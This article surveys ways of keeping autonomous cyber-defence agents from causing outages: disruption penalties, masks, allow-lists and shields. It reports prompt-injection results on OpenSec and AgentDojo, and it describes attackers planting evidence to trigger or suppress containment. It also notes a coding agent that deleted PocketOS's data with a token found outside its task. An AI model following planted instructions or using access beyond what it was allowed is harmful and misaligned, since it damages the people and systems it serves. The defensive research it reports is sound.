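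In the tests where the attacker moves first, a penalty that reduced restores would only help the attacker, because the best strategy is to restore a machine at every step. The sparse positive agents did this, making 100 restores per episode and keeping the average number of compromised machines at 0.90, the lowest possible.

When the defender moves first, the best strategy keeps the attacker out completely. The sparse positive agents came close to this strategy, with 99 decoys and less than one restore per episode. Placing a decoy at every step would also have been a good strategy under the reward with action penalties, because it would have lost only 25 points per episode and left no compromised machines to penalize. Yet the agents trained with that reward made 41 restores per episode. A penalty can make the less disruptive policy score higher, but the agent may never find that policy during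 training.

The scale of the penalties can affect what an agent learns. In theory, dividing every penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks tested this in CAGE 2 with 15 training runs per setting (*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, 2023). They scored every agent with the original penalties, so the results are comparable. Dividing the penalties by ten lowered the average score over 100 steps from −17.0 to −43.7 against an attacker that explores each part of the network in turn, but made almost no difference against one that takes the direct route.

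Another version kept the smallest penalties and multiplied the larger ones by ten. The score against the exploring attacker fell to −42.2. The paper reports only scores, so the agents may have restored more machines, fewer machines, or the wrong ones. If an agent restores fewer machines after a designer raises a disruption penalty, the designer should check whether it has become more selective or just a worse defender.

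*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) advises designers to justify and document their reward functions and make sure they reflect operational needs. It also recommends sparse rewards where agents can still learn from them. But Bates and colleagues note that sparse rewards work well partly because each simulated episode begins with a healthy or nearly healthy network. In incident response, a company may switch on an agent after the attacker has already spread, and the agent would then rarely earn a reward for keeping every machine clean.

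### Language models with a penalty in the score

Language models pose a different problem, because no disruption penalty has shaped their existing behavior. Barnes tested four commercial models on 40 OpenSec incidents each. In every incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine and tries to steal data. The model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains, reset users' accounts and submit a report.

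| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a false containment | Share of incidents with containment that included a false one | Average step of first containment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

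All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also contained innocent targets. The models retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them.

In OpenSec, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made false containments in the fewest incidents but received the lowest reward, while DeepSeek 3.2 made them in 65% of incidents and received the highest. Because OpenSec doesn't penalise missed attacks, a model that acts often can earn a higher reward than a cautious one.

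Sonnet's caution was partly inaction. It would have caused outages in fewer incidents, but it also contained nothing in 15 of its 40. In the 25 incidents where it did act, it made at least one false containment in 18 (72%), slightly worse than DeepSeek's 70%.

These are percentages of incidents, so they are higher than the false containment rate, which is measured per action. The models made 0.42 to 0.44 false containments for every correct one, so roughly 30% of their containments were false. Under OpenSec's penalty, the average containment still earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 points. If the penalty were 4, which would require 80% confidence to break even, the average containment would lose 0.5 points.

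With 40 incidents per model, chance alone could move each percentage by about 15 points in either direction. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet is probably real, but some of the smaller gaps may not be. All four models also have successors, which may behave differently.

In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models each examined a copy of a compromised machine's disk and wrote a plan for repairing the damage. The models reliably found problems that alerts had already exposed but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none detected and repaired everything on any of the ten test systems. These results don't settle whether newer models are more restrained, because a plan written after an attack doesn't show whether the same model would isolate the wrong server during one.

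### Training a language model on the penalty

Barnes also ran a preliminary training experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters. The training used OpenSec's separate rewards for identifying the attacker, containing the attack, resisting planted instructions and finishing quickly. The training algorithm normalised each reward before adding them, so that no single reward would dominate the total.

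After training, the model contained something in 75% of incidents and made a false containment in 70%. Only about one in fifteen of the incidents where it acted had no false containment. It made a correct containment in 47.5% of incidents and submitted a report in 25%.

Barnes compared these results with Sonnet's and concluded that the training had not clearly improved the model's judgement. A comparison with the same model before training would have been more useful, but he gave no results for it, so we can't tell whether training raised or lowered the false containment rate. He suggested first training the model on examples of successful responses, then introducing harder incidents in stages, and requiring the model to verify its evidence before it acts.

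Reinforcement learning can also make a security model too passive. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained another 4-billion-parameter model to sort alerts in a simulated cloud company and close those it judged harmless. After training on labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from real attacks of types it had not seen before. Canale then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a program set the rewards by checking the model's answers against the correct ones. In six runs, the share of attack alerts it closed rose to between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on the labelled examples, by contrast, reduced the share to 13%.

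Canale's model sorted alerts and did not isolate machines, so his experiment did not test a disruption penalty. But an agent that dismisses real attacks also causes fewer outages, because it does less. If Barnes's next training run halves false containment, the share of attacks that the model contains will show whether its judgement has improved.

### When an attacker plants the evidence

An attacker can also try to make the response agent cause the outage. At the furniture wholesaler, the phishing email might end with a fake automated notice from the IT department that the invoice server has contacted the same malicious domain. If the agent isolates the server in response, the attacker has stopped the invoices without breaking into the server.

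OpenSec includes three kinds of planted text. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions affected the models' actions in 0% to 7% of incidents, and complex or multilingual instructions did so in 0% to 10%. The third kind, text that fits the incident, like the invented note about the invoice server, affected GPT-5.2 most often, in 25% of incidents. It affected Sonnet in 20%, despite that model's caution about containment, and Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 in 15% each.

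Barnes counted a violation whenever a model gave a tool a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Searching the logs for a planted machine name would count, even though that could be a sensible way to check the planted text's claim. The figures therefore overstate how often planted text caused a false containment, and Barnes doesn't report false containments separately.

OpenSec deducts 2 points for each violation, four times the penalty for a false containment. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty still committed violations in 37.5% of incidents. Without a result from before training, it's impossible to tell whether the penalty reduced violations.

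A larger penalty for false containment would offer some protection, because the agent would need stronger evidence before acting and the attacker would have to forge more of it. But the penalty doesn't help the agent recognise forged evidence. If the attacker can plant an email, a log entry and an alert that agree with one another, the agent may still become confident enough to act.

Attackers can use the same technique to prevent a response. In Canale's experiments, language models removed 90% of the false alarms they examined but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. They dismissed more when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into a field the models read. Telling the model to distrust alarming text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can forge reassuring text just as easily.

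### Rewards and advice from language models

Some researchers use a language model to help write the reward, then train a separate agent with that reward. This could save a designer from setting dozens of penalties by hand, but the model could also accidentally remove a disruption penalty.

Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a reward table that human experts had helped to write. The table was for Cyberwheel, a simulator in which their defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The table deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. When prompted to make the defender more proactive, the model replaced this penalty with a 20-point bonus and added a 5-point penalty for doing nothing. After the researchers refined the prompt, the model produced a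 version that deducted 5 points for placing a decoy.

The researchers measured how long each defender delayed the attacker's first damaging action. They reported the step before which the attacker had a 5% chance of taking that action.

| Attack rewards used in training | Experts' penalty of 20 | Bonus of 20 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
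| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Against the standard attacker, the bonus led to many more decoys than the experts' penalty, but it never gave the longest delay. Reducing the penalty worked better than replacing it with a bonus in two of the three cases and equally well in the third. But the differences are only a few steps over 50 test episodes, and the three attackers followed the same script. The labels "stealthy" and "aggressive" refer to changes in the points attached to the attacker's actions.

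Cyberwheel's defender cannot isolate a machine, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about disruptive containment. But if a language model made the same change from a penalty to a bonus for an agent that could isolate machines, the agent would gain 20 points for every isolation, whether or not an attacker was there. A person should at least check that every disruptive action still has a negative value.

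In *Ask the Expert* (2026), Martinez, Satyam and colleagues left the simulator's penalties in place and used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as an adviser during training. At regular intervals, they gave it a summary of recent situations in which an attack was spreading. In CAGE 2, it recommended analysing a machine, removing the attacker's access or restoring the machine. The agent earned a small bonus when it chose the recommended action or a related one. The researchers discarded the language model after training, so it could not slow down a response.

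The method favours disruption in one respect. If the language model gives no advice about a newly compromised machine, the full bonus goes to restoring it, the most disruptive of the three actions. But the bonus is at most 0.01 points, or 1% of CAGE 2's restore penalty.

Agents with the adviser scored somewhat better in CAGE 2. Against the direct attacker, they finished with an average score of −17.9, compared with −21.5 for ordinary training. Against the exploring attacker, the scores were −28.6 and −30.4. These totals include the restore penalties, but Martinez and colleagues didn't report the number of restores. The 3.6-point improvement against the direct attacker could come from three or four fewer restores per episode, or from more restores that prevented greater losses elsewhere.

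Disruption is easier to check when the reward has a separate term for it. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one reward term for the ordinary penalty on an action and another for unnecessary disruption, such as isolating a healthy machine. It uses the same reward for reinforcement-learning agents, language models and combinations of the two. Adding up the disruption term alone would show which of them interrupts the most legitimate work, even when their total scores are the same.

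## How do action masks and allow-lists stop an action?

Action masks and allow-lists block a forbidden action no matter how highly the agent scores it, so either can stop an agent from isolating a database server. But if the rules permit the agent to isolate laptops, it can still isolate a healthy one. The rules therefore do more to limit the damage from mistakes than to make them rarer.

### From scores to probabilities

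A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually contains a neural network that gives each action a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all actions).

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's response agent suspects an intruder and has four actions to choose from. A mask forbids it from isolating the database.

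| Action | Score | Probability without the mask | Score after masking | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 8.3% | 1 | 21.2% |
| Isolate the laptop | 2 | 22.5% | 2 | 57.6% |
| Disable the clerk's account | 1 | 8.3% | 1 | 21.2% |
| Isolate the database | 3 | 61.0% | −∞ | 0% |

The mask acts after the network has scored the actions and before the agent chooses one. It replaces the database action's score with minus infinity. Since e to that power is zero, softmax gives the action a probability of zero. Its previous 61% is divided among the other actions in proportion to their existing probabilities, so isolating the laptop remains 2.7 times as likely as waiting.

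The mask has also made the agent more likely to disable the clerk's account. If that account sends the nightly invoices, the mask protects the database but raises the risk of an invoicing outage.

A disruption penalty would instead lower the database's score during training. If that score fell from 3 to −3, the agent would still isolate the database in about one of every 260 such decisions.

Programmers often use a very large negative number in place of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives minus 100 million as an example. The result is the same unless the mask forbids all four actions. Their scores would then be equal, and softmax would give each forbidden action a 25% chance, so a mask should always leave waiting available.

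Masking also affects what the agent learns. In an example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions have equal scores, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for the action it picks. Without a mask, training raises the chosen action's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. If one of the others is masked, training raises the chosen action's score by 0.67, lowers the two remaining scores by 0.33, and leaves the masked action's score unchanged. The agent gets no evidence about the masked action, so it never learns whether that action would have been harmful.

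### Impossible actions and harmful actions

Some actions are impossible or pointless at a given moment, such as restoring a machine while another restore is still running on it. Masking these actions speeds up training without preventing the agent from responding to any attack, because a good policy would never need them.

An agent can isolate a domain controller, but doing so risks disrupting the company's logins. Masking that action prevents this disruption, though it may also remove the best response to an attack on the controller itself.

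Most published results on masks in cyber defence concern blocking impossible actions. For example, a check keeps H-MARL Expert, the CAGE 4 defender, from requesting restores while it is busy.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, also recommends masks for actions that are meaningless or infeasible in the current state. Letting an agent choose such actions in a simulator can cause undefined behaviour and waste training time. The guide points to a method that derives the mask from written preconditions for each action. For example, a restore might require that the machine is reachable and running no other job.

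The guide says an action's feasibility depends partly on the agent's privileges. A company could therefore withhold the privilege to isolate its domain controller and mask that action as infeasible. But the guide recommends masks for realism and efficient training, not for preventing outages.

### A masking experiment on a simulated ship

*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested masks in a simulator of the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. At each step the agent could contain a machine, remove its malware, return it to service or wait. An episode ended when the agent removed every infection, the attacker compromised every critical machine, or 50 steps passed.

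The researchers used three levels of difficulty. In the hardest, each machine had a 3% chance of raising a false alert at every step, and an infected machine had only a 75% chance of raising a real one. Some alerts arrived up to two steps late, and a quarter of the agent's actions failed.

They wrote five masks with help from a security expert:

- The agent cannot contain or clean a machine that has no alert.
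- It cannot contain a machine that it has already contained.
- It cannot clean or recover a machine before containing it.
- It cannot start a new action on a machine while another is in progress.
- It cannot recover a critical machine that is already online.

Wilson and colleagues trained agents for 2.5 million steps and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They also tried a curriculum that starts with the easy setting and moves on to the harder ones. For comparison, they wrote a simple defender that follows a fixed list of priorities. The table gives the average reward per episode.

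| Difficulty | No mask | Mask | Curriculum | Mask and curriculum | Fixed priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.977 | 0.977 | – | – | 0.988 |
| Medium | 0.104 | 0.816 | – | – | 0.883 |
| Hard | −2.791 | −0.743 | −0.569 | 0.137 | −1.895 |

In the easy setting, masking only sped up training. Masked agents reached their best score within 100,000 steps, compared with about a million without the mask. In the hard setting, masking also greatly improved the final result, although the curriculum alone did slightly better. The fixed priorities still beat the masked agent at medium difficulty, so a company with fairly reliable alerts might not need a learned agent.

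Four of the five masks exclude actions that are impossible, redundant or out of order. The other lets the agent contain a machine only if it has raised an alert. This is the only mask that directly limits false containment, and it depends on accurate alerts. At a false-alert rate of 3% per step, a healthy machine has a 78% chance of raising at least one alert over 50 steps, and each alert lets the agent contain the machine. The mask also prevents the agent from containing an infected machine that hasn't raised an alert.

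Another mask could increase disruption. It requires the agent to contain a machine before cleaning it, so the agent cannot remove malware while the machine stays in service. Wilson and colleagues report rewards but not containments, so the overall effect on disruption is unknown.

They also warn that a company must keep the same masks when it uses the trained agent. They leave masks based on safety-critical criteria to future work.

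### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a simple strategy game in which workers gather resources. To act, the agent had to choose a square that held one of its own units, and usually only two squares did. The smallest map had 16 squares and the largest had 576, so larger maps had more invalid choices but about the same number of valid ones.

One group of agents had a mask that limited them to valid units. Other groups lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The researchers trained each agent for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four random seeds. A score of 40 counted as solving the task.

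| Map | Squares | Mask | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 1 | Mask in training but not in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 | 1 | 0.25 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 17.4 |

The mask worked on every map, but the best penalty worked only on the smallest. Agents with a mask found their first reward after less than 0.1% of training, compared with 0.4% to 3.4% for agents with penalties. Most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid units, but on the larger maps they gathered almost nothing. A response agent that behaved the same way would cause few outages but would also stop few attacks.

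The last column shows the results for agents trained with a mask that was then removed. These agents still did much better than the penalised ones on the larger maps, but on the largest they chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They had never needed to learn which units were invalid. If a company trained a response agent with "isolate the database" masked and a software update later disabled the mask, the agent might isolate the database at the first opportunity.

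Engineers also have to include the mask in the training calculation. In another test, Huang and Ontañón applied the mask when the agent chose actions but ignored it when updating the agent. These agents still scored well, but on the largest map they took 49% of the training period to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Their policies also changed much more sharply between updates, which could cause problems in harder tasks.

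An invalid move in µRTS does nothing, so the experiment compares how well agents learn, not how much damage they do. Isolating a server, by contrast, is sometimes the right action, and a penalty lets the agent learn when to do it. The result is therefore strong evidence for masking impossible actions but much weaker evidence for masking harmful ones.

Later work mostly agrees that training with masks produces better agents. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, finding that agents without masks learn to avoid actions too broadly. When training lowers an invalid action's score in one situation, it changes network parameters that also affect other situations. The agent can then become very unlikely to choose that action in a situation it hasn't yet met, even if the action is valid there.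 The paper proves that, for a common type of policy, the action's probability can shrink exponentially, and it confirms the effect in three game environments.

Encouraging the agent to try more actions at random reduces the problem but makes learning less efficient. A mask avoids this trade-off. If disruption penalties have a similar effect, an agent that learns not to restore healthy servers may also be less likely to restore a compromised server in an unfamiliar attack. No one appears to have tested this in a cyber-defence simulator.

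Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which actions are feasible, so that the agent could work without a perfect mask from the simulator. This would help in a real network, where nobody has complete information about every machine. But a classifier can be wrong, so it is a poor substitute for a fixed rule about a protected asset.

Masking doesn't always help. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) reports that every reinforcement-learning algorithm tested did worse with masks on a computer-aided design task. The paper suggests that the mask may have restricted exploration too much, or that the agents may have lost useful feedback from obvious mistakes.

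Researchers have also tried to train the agent itself to avoid invalid actions. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) proposes an extra training term that lowers the probability of these actions, so that a factory scheduler relies less on an external mask. This could make a response agent safer if its mask failed. But the probability only gets close to zero, so the company would still need the mask for any action it wants to forbid outright.

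An agent can earn a high reward while often breaking a rule. In one test in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), a simulated walking robot trained without a mask earned slightly more reward than one with a mask, even though only 0.05% of the unmasked robot's actions were within the permitted set. A company that compares response agents by their total reward could miss such violations, so it should count forbidden actions separately.

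### Where to put an allow-list for a language model

A language model with tools acts by writing requests that other software carries out, such as a call to isolate the host "db-01". An engineer can put an allow-list in the prompt, but it can be a hard constraint only if it is in the software that handles the request or in the credentials that software uses.

If the rule "isolate only laptops" is only in the prompt, the model may still request the isolation of a server such as db-01, and the software will carry it out. If the engineer puts the rule in the tool interface, the software checks the host's name against a list of laptops and refuses the request. This check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it still works if an attacker has planted a convincing argument in the logs.

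However, the agent may have another way to reach the database. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a token it had found outside its task. A filter on the agent's usual tools might not have caught that, but a token without permission to delete databases would have stopped it. Credentials are usually less precise than a filter, because permission to isolate hosts may apply equally on a quiet night and a busy morning. It makes sense to use both, with narrow credentials as the outer limit and more detailed rules in the tool interface.

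*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces such rules in the tool interface. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. At the wholesaler, one rule might allow the agent to isolate any host on the laptop list, and another might forbid it from disabling the account that sends the invoices. Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it returns an error that explains why, so the agent can try something else.

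Engineers can write fixed rules that apply to every task, which would suit protected assets. Progent also uses a language model to write narrower rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each revision would allow anything new. Progent automatically applies revisions that only remove permissions, but revisions that add permissions need approval.

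This design assumes the original task comes from a trusted user. In incident response, an alert may start the agent instead, and an attacker can influence the alert's text. A company would therefore need to base the first set of rules on something the attacker cannot write, such as the alert type.

### What tool permissions prevent and what they cost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles banking, travel, messages and office work while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent running GPT-4o. With Progent, the rate fell to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions to the rules asked for more permissions.

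On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped those as well.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept the agents' success at legitimate tasks about the same. A simpler defence, which allowed or blocked whole tools without looking at their arguments, did worse on both task success and security because it either blocked a tool that the agent needed or left the tool open to misuse. For a response agent, a rule that allows or forbids all host isolation would have the same problem.

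The researchers don't report how much delay Progent adds. Checking a rule should be almost instant, but Progent may call a language model once or twice after a tool call to revise the rules, which could take seconds.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) measured the delay from checking rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to look for and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. Each check took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that wrote code, whose complete runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for simulated household robots, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. The checks therefore added almost no delay, but if the response is to ask a person, the agent also has to wait for the answer.

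Wang and colleagues tested the household robots on ten types of hazard, including fire, electric shock and broken objects. The robots carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. The rules also reduced their success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, so they lost about one in 13 of the safe tasks they would otherwise have completed.

In the coding tests, the rules also flagged programs that the researchers considered harmless. Of the 333 programs flagged across 25 types of risk, the researchers let 58 (17%) run for this reason. A response agent with equally broad rules would often have to wait for a person before taking a safe action.

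These results are encouraging because they show that software can reliably enforce a clear rule on a tool call. But neither system was tested with an agent responding to a network attack. The tests also didn't measure how many outages such rules would prevent, which depends on whether someone can write the right rules for a changing network.

### What a rule about single actions misses

A permitted action can still hit the wrong target. Suppose an agent isolates 60 machines in a month, and 12 of them, two servers and ten laptops, are healthy. A rule against isolating servers would prevent two of those mistakes, but the false containment rate would fall only from 20% (12 of 60) to 17% (10 of 58). The rule might still prevent most of the disruption, because isolating the two servers could be more disruptive than isolating the ten laptops.

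An attacker can also exploit actions that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires. If an agent needs permission to isolate laptops, a forged log entry could still cause it to isolate the finance director's laptop, and Progent would not block the action.

Actions that are each permitted can together cause an outage. Suppose the wholesaler's website runs on four servers and needs at least two of them. A rule that allows the agent to isolate any web server would allow it to isolate a third, and the site would go down. An engineer could fix this with a mask that depends on the state of the network and forbids further isolations once two servers are offline. Two agents acting at once might still each see one server offline and isolate a different one, so a single program would need to keep the count and approve one request at a time.

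Some combinations are harder to anticipate. If the website reaches the database through one network switch, isolating the switch has much the same effect as isolating the database. A list that protects only the database would still allow the agent to isolate the switch. The engineer could add the switch to the list, but a large network has too many such dependencies to find by hand. Shields are meant to catch such cases.

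Rules also depend on an accurate list of assets. If the wholesaler installs a new database server and nobody adds it to the list of protected machines, a mask based on that list will let the agent isolate it. An allow-list of laptops would block this, because the new server isn't on it. But an allow-list can go out of date too. If a technician turns an old laptop into the machine that prints delivery labels and leaves it on the list, the agent can isolate it and stop the day's deliveries. The agent also cannot isolate a newly bought laptop during an attack until someone adds it to the list.

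Wang and colleagues saw similar gaps when they asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for AgentSpec. The rules caught 87% of risky programs, but some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Another rule, meant to prevent spills, was too broad and banned a household robot from pouring anything, including water for a plant.

Hand-written rules are also prone to error, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out in a critique of Progent. Progent's guarantees hold only if its rules are correct and complete. The critique adds that text planted by an attacker could lead Progent to loosen its rules during a task. Progent's approval step is meant to catch this, but a person or an automatic setting can still approve the wrong change.

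Companies can reduce these errors by checking a machine's current role when the agent asks to isolate it, instead of relying on a list copied months earlier. They can also test the rules regularly by submitting requests that the software should refuse, with the final step disconnected so that a failed test doesn't take down the database.

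## How does a shield judge an action by its consequences?

A shield permits an action only if the agent could still keep a chosen rule afterwards, whatever the attacker did next. A mask that keeps the agent from isolating more than two of the furniture wholesaler's four web servers, for example, protects the site only from the agent. If the agent has isolated two servers and the attacker crashes another, only one is left and the site goes down. A shield that accounted for the attacker's next move would have blocked the second isolation.

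### Working backwards from a broken rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield for a learning agent. An engineer writes a rule about states, such as "at least two web servers are running", and a simplified model of how the system can change. A program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings and finds every winning state, meaning a state from which the agent can keep the rule satisfied forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a winning state.

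One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and once opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could reach 100 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which makes it an action mask that depends on the state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that provides shields in this form. In one of its tests, an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

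A shield can also check an action after the agent chooses it and replace it with a safe one if it is unsafe. This works with an agent that is already trained. But the replacement can be any safe action, so a shield that stops the agent from isolating a server might isolate a healthy laptop instead. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

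They also compared shields with penalties in a small grid world containing walls and bombs. An agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, while a shielded agent did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded agent never crashed. In both cases the engineers could describe the danger accurately, which is much harder in a company network.

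### A network of five machines

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, applied the method to a simulated network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each host has one of five statuses:

- clean;
- compromised, which means the attacker has access and the agent doesn't know;
- detected, which means the attacker has access and the agent knows;
- isolated by the agent;
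- destroyed, which means the attacker has taken the host offline, though the agent can repair it.

The attacker and the agent take turns. The agent can wait, monitor a host, isolate it, reconnect it or repair it. With five hosts, this gives 25 actions. The attacker can wait, spread along a network link or destroy a host it controls, but it can try to destroy a host only twice.

Under the rule, the database and backup must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time. At least three hosts must also stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. This limits disruptive containment, because the agent can never have more than two hosts isolated at once.

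The five hosts have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of statuses. The program also tracks whose turn it is, whether either part of the rule has failed and how many times the attacker has attempted destruction. This gives

3,125 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000 states.

In 100,000 of these states, the record shows that the rule has already failed. The program marks them as losing and works backwards from them. If it is the attacker's turn, a state is losing when at least one of the attacker's moves leads to a losing state. If it is the agent's turn, a state is losing only when all 25 of the agent's actions lead to losing states.

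| Pass | New losing states | Total losing states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100,000 |
| 1 | 19,238 | 119,238 |
| 2 | 6,392 | 125,630 |
| 3 | 256 | 125,886 |
| 4 | 384 | 126,270 |

Another pass finds no more losing states, so 23,730 winning states remain. From the 384 states found on the fourth pass, the attacker can force a violation, but only after four moves, counting both sides' turns. Checking only each action's immediate effect would miss that danger.

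The attack starts with one compromised host and four clean ones. Because that state is winning, Hsain and Almuhammadi certify that the network is defensible. Winning states make up 15.8% of the total, but this isn't the probability of a successful defence, because the total includes many states that could never occur in an actual attack.

### One isolation too many

In the paper's sample attack, the attacker starts on the gateway, reaches the workstation through a forgotten VPN link, and then spreads to the database. The agent isolates the database, the attacker destroys the workstation, and it is then the agent's turn again.

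| Host | Status | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Compromised | Yes |
| Web server | Clean | Yes |
| Workstation | Destroyed | No |
| Database | Isolated | No |
| Backup | Clean | Yes |

Exactly three hosts are active, so isolating any of them would break the rule. This is true even of the gateway, where the attacker is.

Waiting would also be a mistake. The attacker can destroy one more host, and destroying the gateway would leave only two hosts active. The agent therefore needs a fourth active host before the attacker moves. Only two of its 25 actions, repairing the workstation and reconnecting the database, provide one. The shield must block the other 23, whereas a mask that checked only the immediate result would block three.

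Repairing the workstation is safe. Even if the attacker then destroys the gateway, three hosts remain active and the attacker has no destruction attempts left. But protecting availability this way lets the attacker keep its access to the gateway for at least one more turn.

### Five guarantees with different results

Hsain and Almuhammadi repeated the calculation after changing the network's links, the attacker's limits or the rule. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, restricting both to moves that kept the game within the winning states. They ran the training ten times for each configuration and measured the average share of clean hosts over the last 200 of 3,000 episodes.

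| Configuration | Winning states | Agent's actions permitted | Hosts clean on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network and rule | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| More links between hosts | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destruction | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| At least two active hosts instead of three | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| VPN link removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five configurations received the certificate, but only 22.7% of hosts stayed clean in the network with more links, compared with 80.7% in the one without the VPN link. The two networks have almost the same number of winning states and about the same share of permitted actions. The extra links help the attacker spread faster without removing any of the agent's responses, so the agent can still follow the rule while losing most of the network.

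A guaranteed network can be in terrible condition. Suppose the backup is isolated, and the attacker controls the other four hosts and can destroy only one more. No host is clean, but four are active and the isolated backup doesn't count as compromised, so the agent could satisfy the rule forever by doing nothing.

The rule would also hold if the agent isolated two healthy hosts and never reconnected them. Isolated and compromised hosts both count as not clean, so the share of clean hosts doesn't show whether the agent isolated healthy hosts or an attacker compromised them. Hsain and Almuhammadi don't report how many healthy hosts the agent isolated, so their results don't show how much false containment the shield prevented.

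Reducing the required number of active hosts from three to two increased the winning states by 43% and the share of permitted actions by 10 percentage points. The share of clean hosts also rose, from 53.9% to 77.9%. But the weaker rule lets one more host go offline. Removing the VPN link kept slightly more hosts clean without weakening the rule, so a company would be better off looking for unnecessary links before it accepts a larger outage.

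The share of permitted actions averages over many states and includes actions that would do nothing, such as repairing a working host, so it does not measure the agent's coverage. The average was 71.8%, but during the sample attack the agent had at most two permitted actions out of 25.

### An earlier agent that checked twice

In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) built a response agent that checked its actions before and after executing them. They tested it in a simulated industrial network with 100 or 200 devices. Detectors gave each device a risk score. The agent could adjust how many detectors were running, change the score at which it reimaged a device, or reimage devices directly.

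Before each action, a logic program checked whether the detectors could stay within their expected energy limit while every device kept a minimum number of them. If they couldn't, the agent did not execute the action. It received a penalty and chose again within the same time step.

After executing an action, the agent checked the actual energy use and the loss from reimaging healthy devices. It received another penalty if either exceeded its limit. This check on disruption came too late to prevent the outage and could only discourage the agent from causing another. Unlike a shield, the check before execution didn't examine the attacker's possible replies.

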